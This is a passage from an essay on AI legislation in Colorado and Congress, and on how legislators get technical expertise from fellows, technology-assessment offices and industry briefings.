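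Federal pressure can't have started Colorado's retreat from its AI law. State leaders promised in 2024 to revise the law, before President Trump returned to office, and the working group published its framework in March 2026, a month before xAI sued. The December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws and the lawsuit may have made a deal more urgent. Governor Polis also had his own reasons to want one. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that he had publicly supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

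Competition with China featured much more in Congress than in Colorado, where legislators worried about losing companies to other American states. Informed disagreement also explains a good deal in Congress, because Cruz and Warner objected to specific features of each other's approach. Opinions don't simply follow party lines. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found divisions within both parties, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has called for mandatory testing before release.

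Lack of understanding alone therefore seems a weak explanation for these outcomes, although nobody measured what the legislators knew when they voted. Lack of understanding may still affect who has influence, because a legislator who can't judge whether an impact assessment takes two days or two months has to rely on somebody else's estimate.

### Who teaches the legislators?

Legislators get some of their expertise from colleagues and from fellowship programs. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) notes that state legislators with scientific training often act as trusted sources for the others. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since the 1970s, usually for a year. These fellows can explain a technical bill to the members voting on it, but the offices may lose that knowledge when the fellows leave.

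A permanent technical office can build knowledge over decades. Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies before a new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. Critics complained that its reports often took too long to help with a vote. That problem would be worse for AI, because a study that takes a year could be out of date before publication. Congress has since expanded technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, and Britain's Parliament has its own office for science and technology. Rebuilding a larger American office might be difficult because, in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans were 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's expertise in AI.

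Companies and campaign groups fill part of the gap with briefings, draft laws and expert witnesses. They often know the subject best, and a legislator who refused to hear from OpenAI would miss information that nobody else has. But they may also want a particular law, and they can mislead without saying anything false, for example by describing the cost of a test in detail and leaving out the errors it would find.

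Disclosing who pays for a briefing helps, but legislators still may not know which facts are missing. Hearing from the other side helps more, if it can afford to send someone. Legislators also need staff who can check disputed claims. In Colorado, an independent technical office could have timed some trial assessments during the two years of negotiations and told both sides what they cost.
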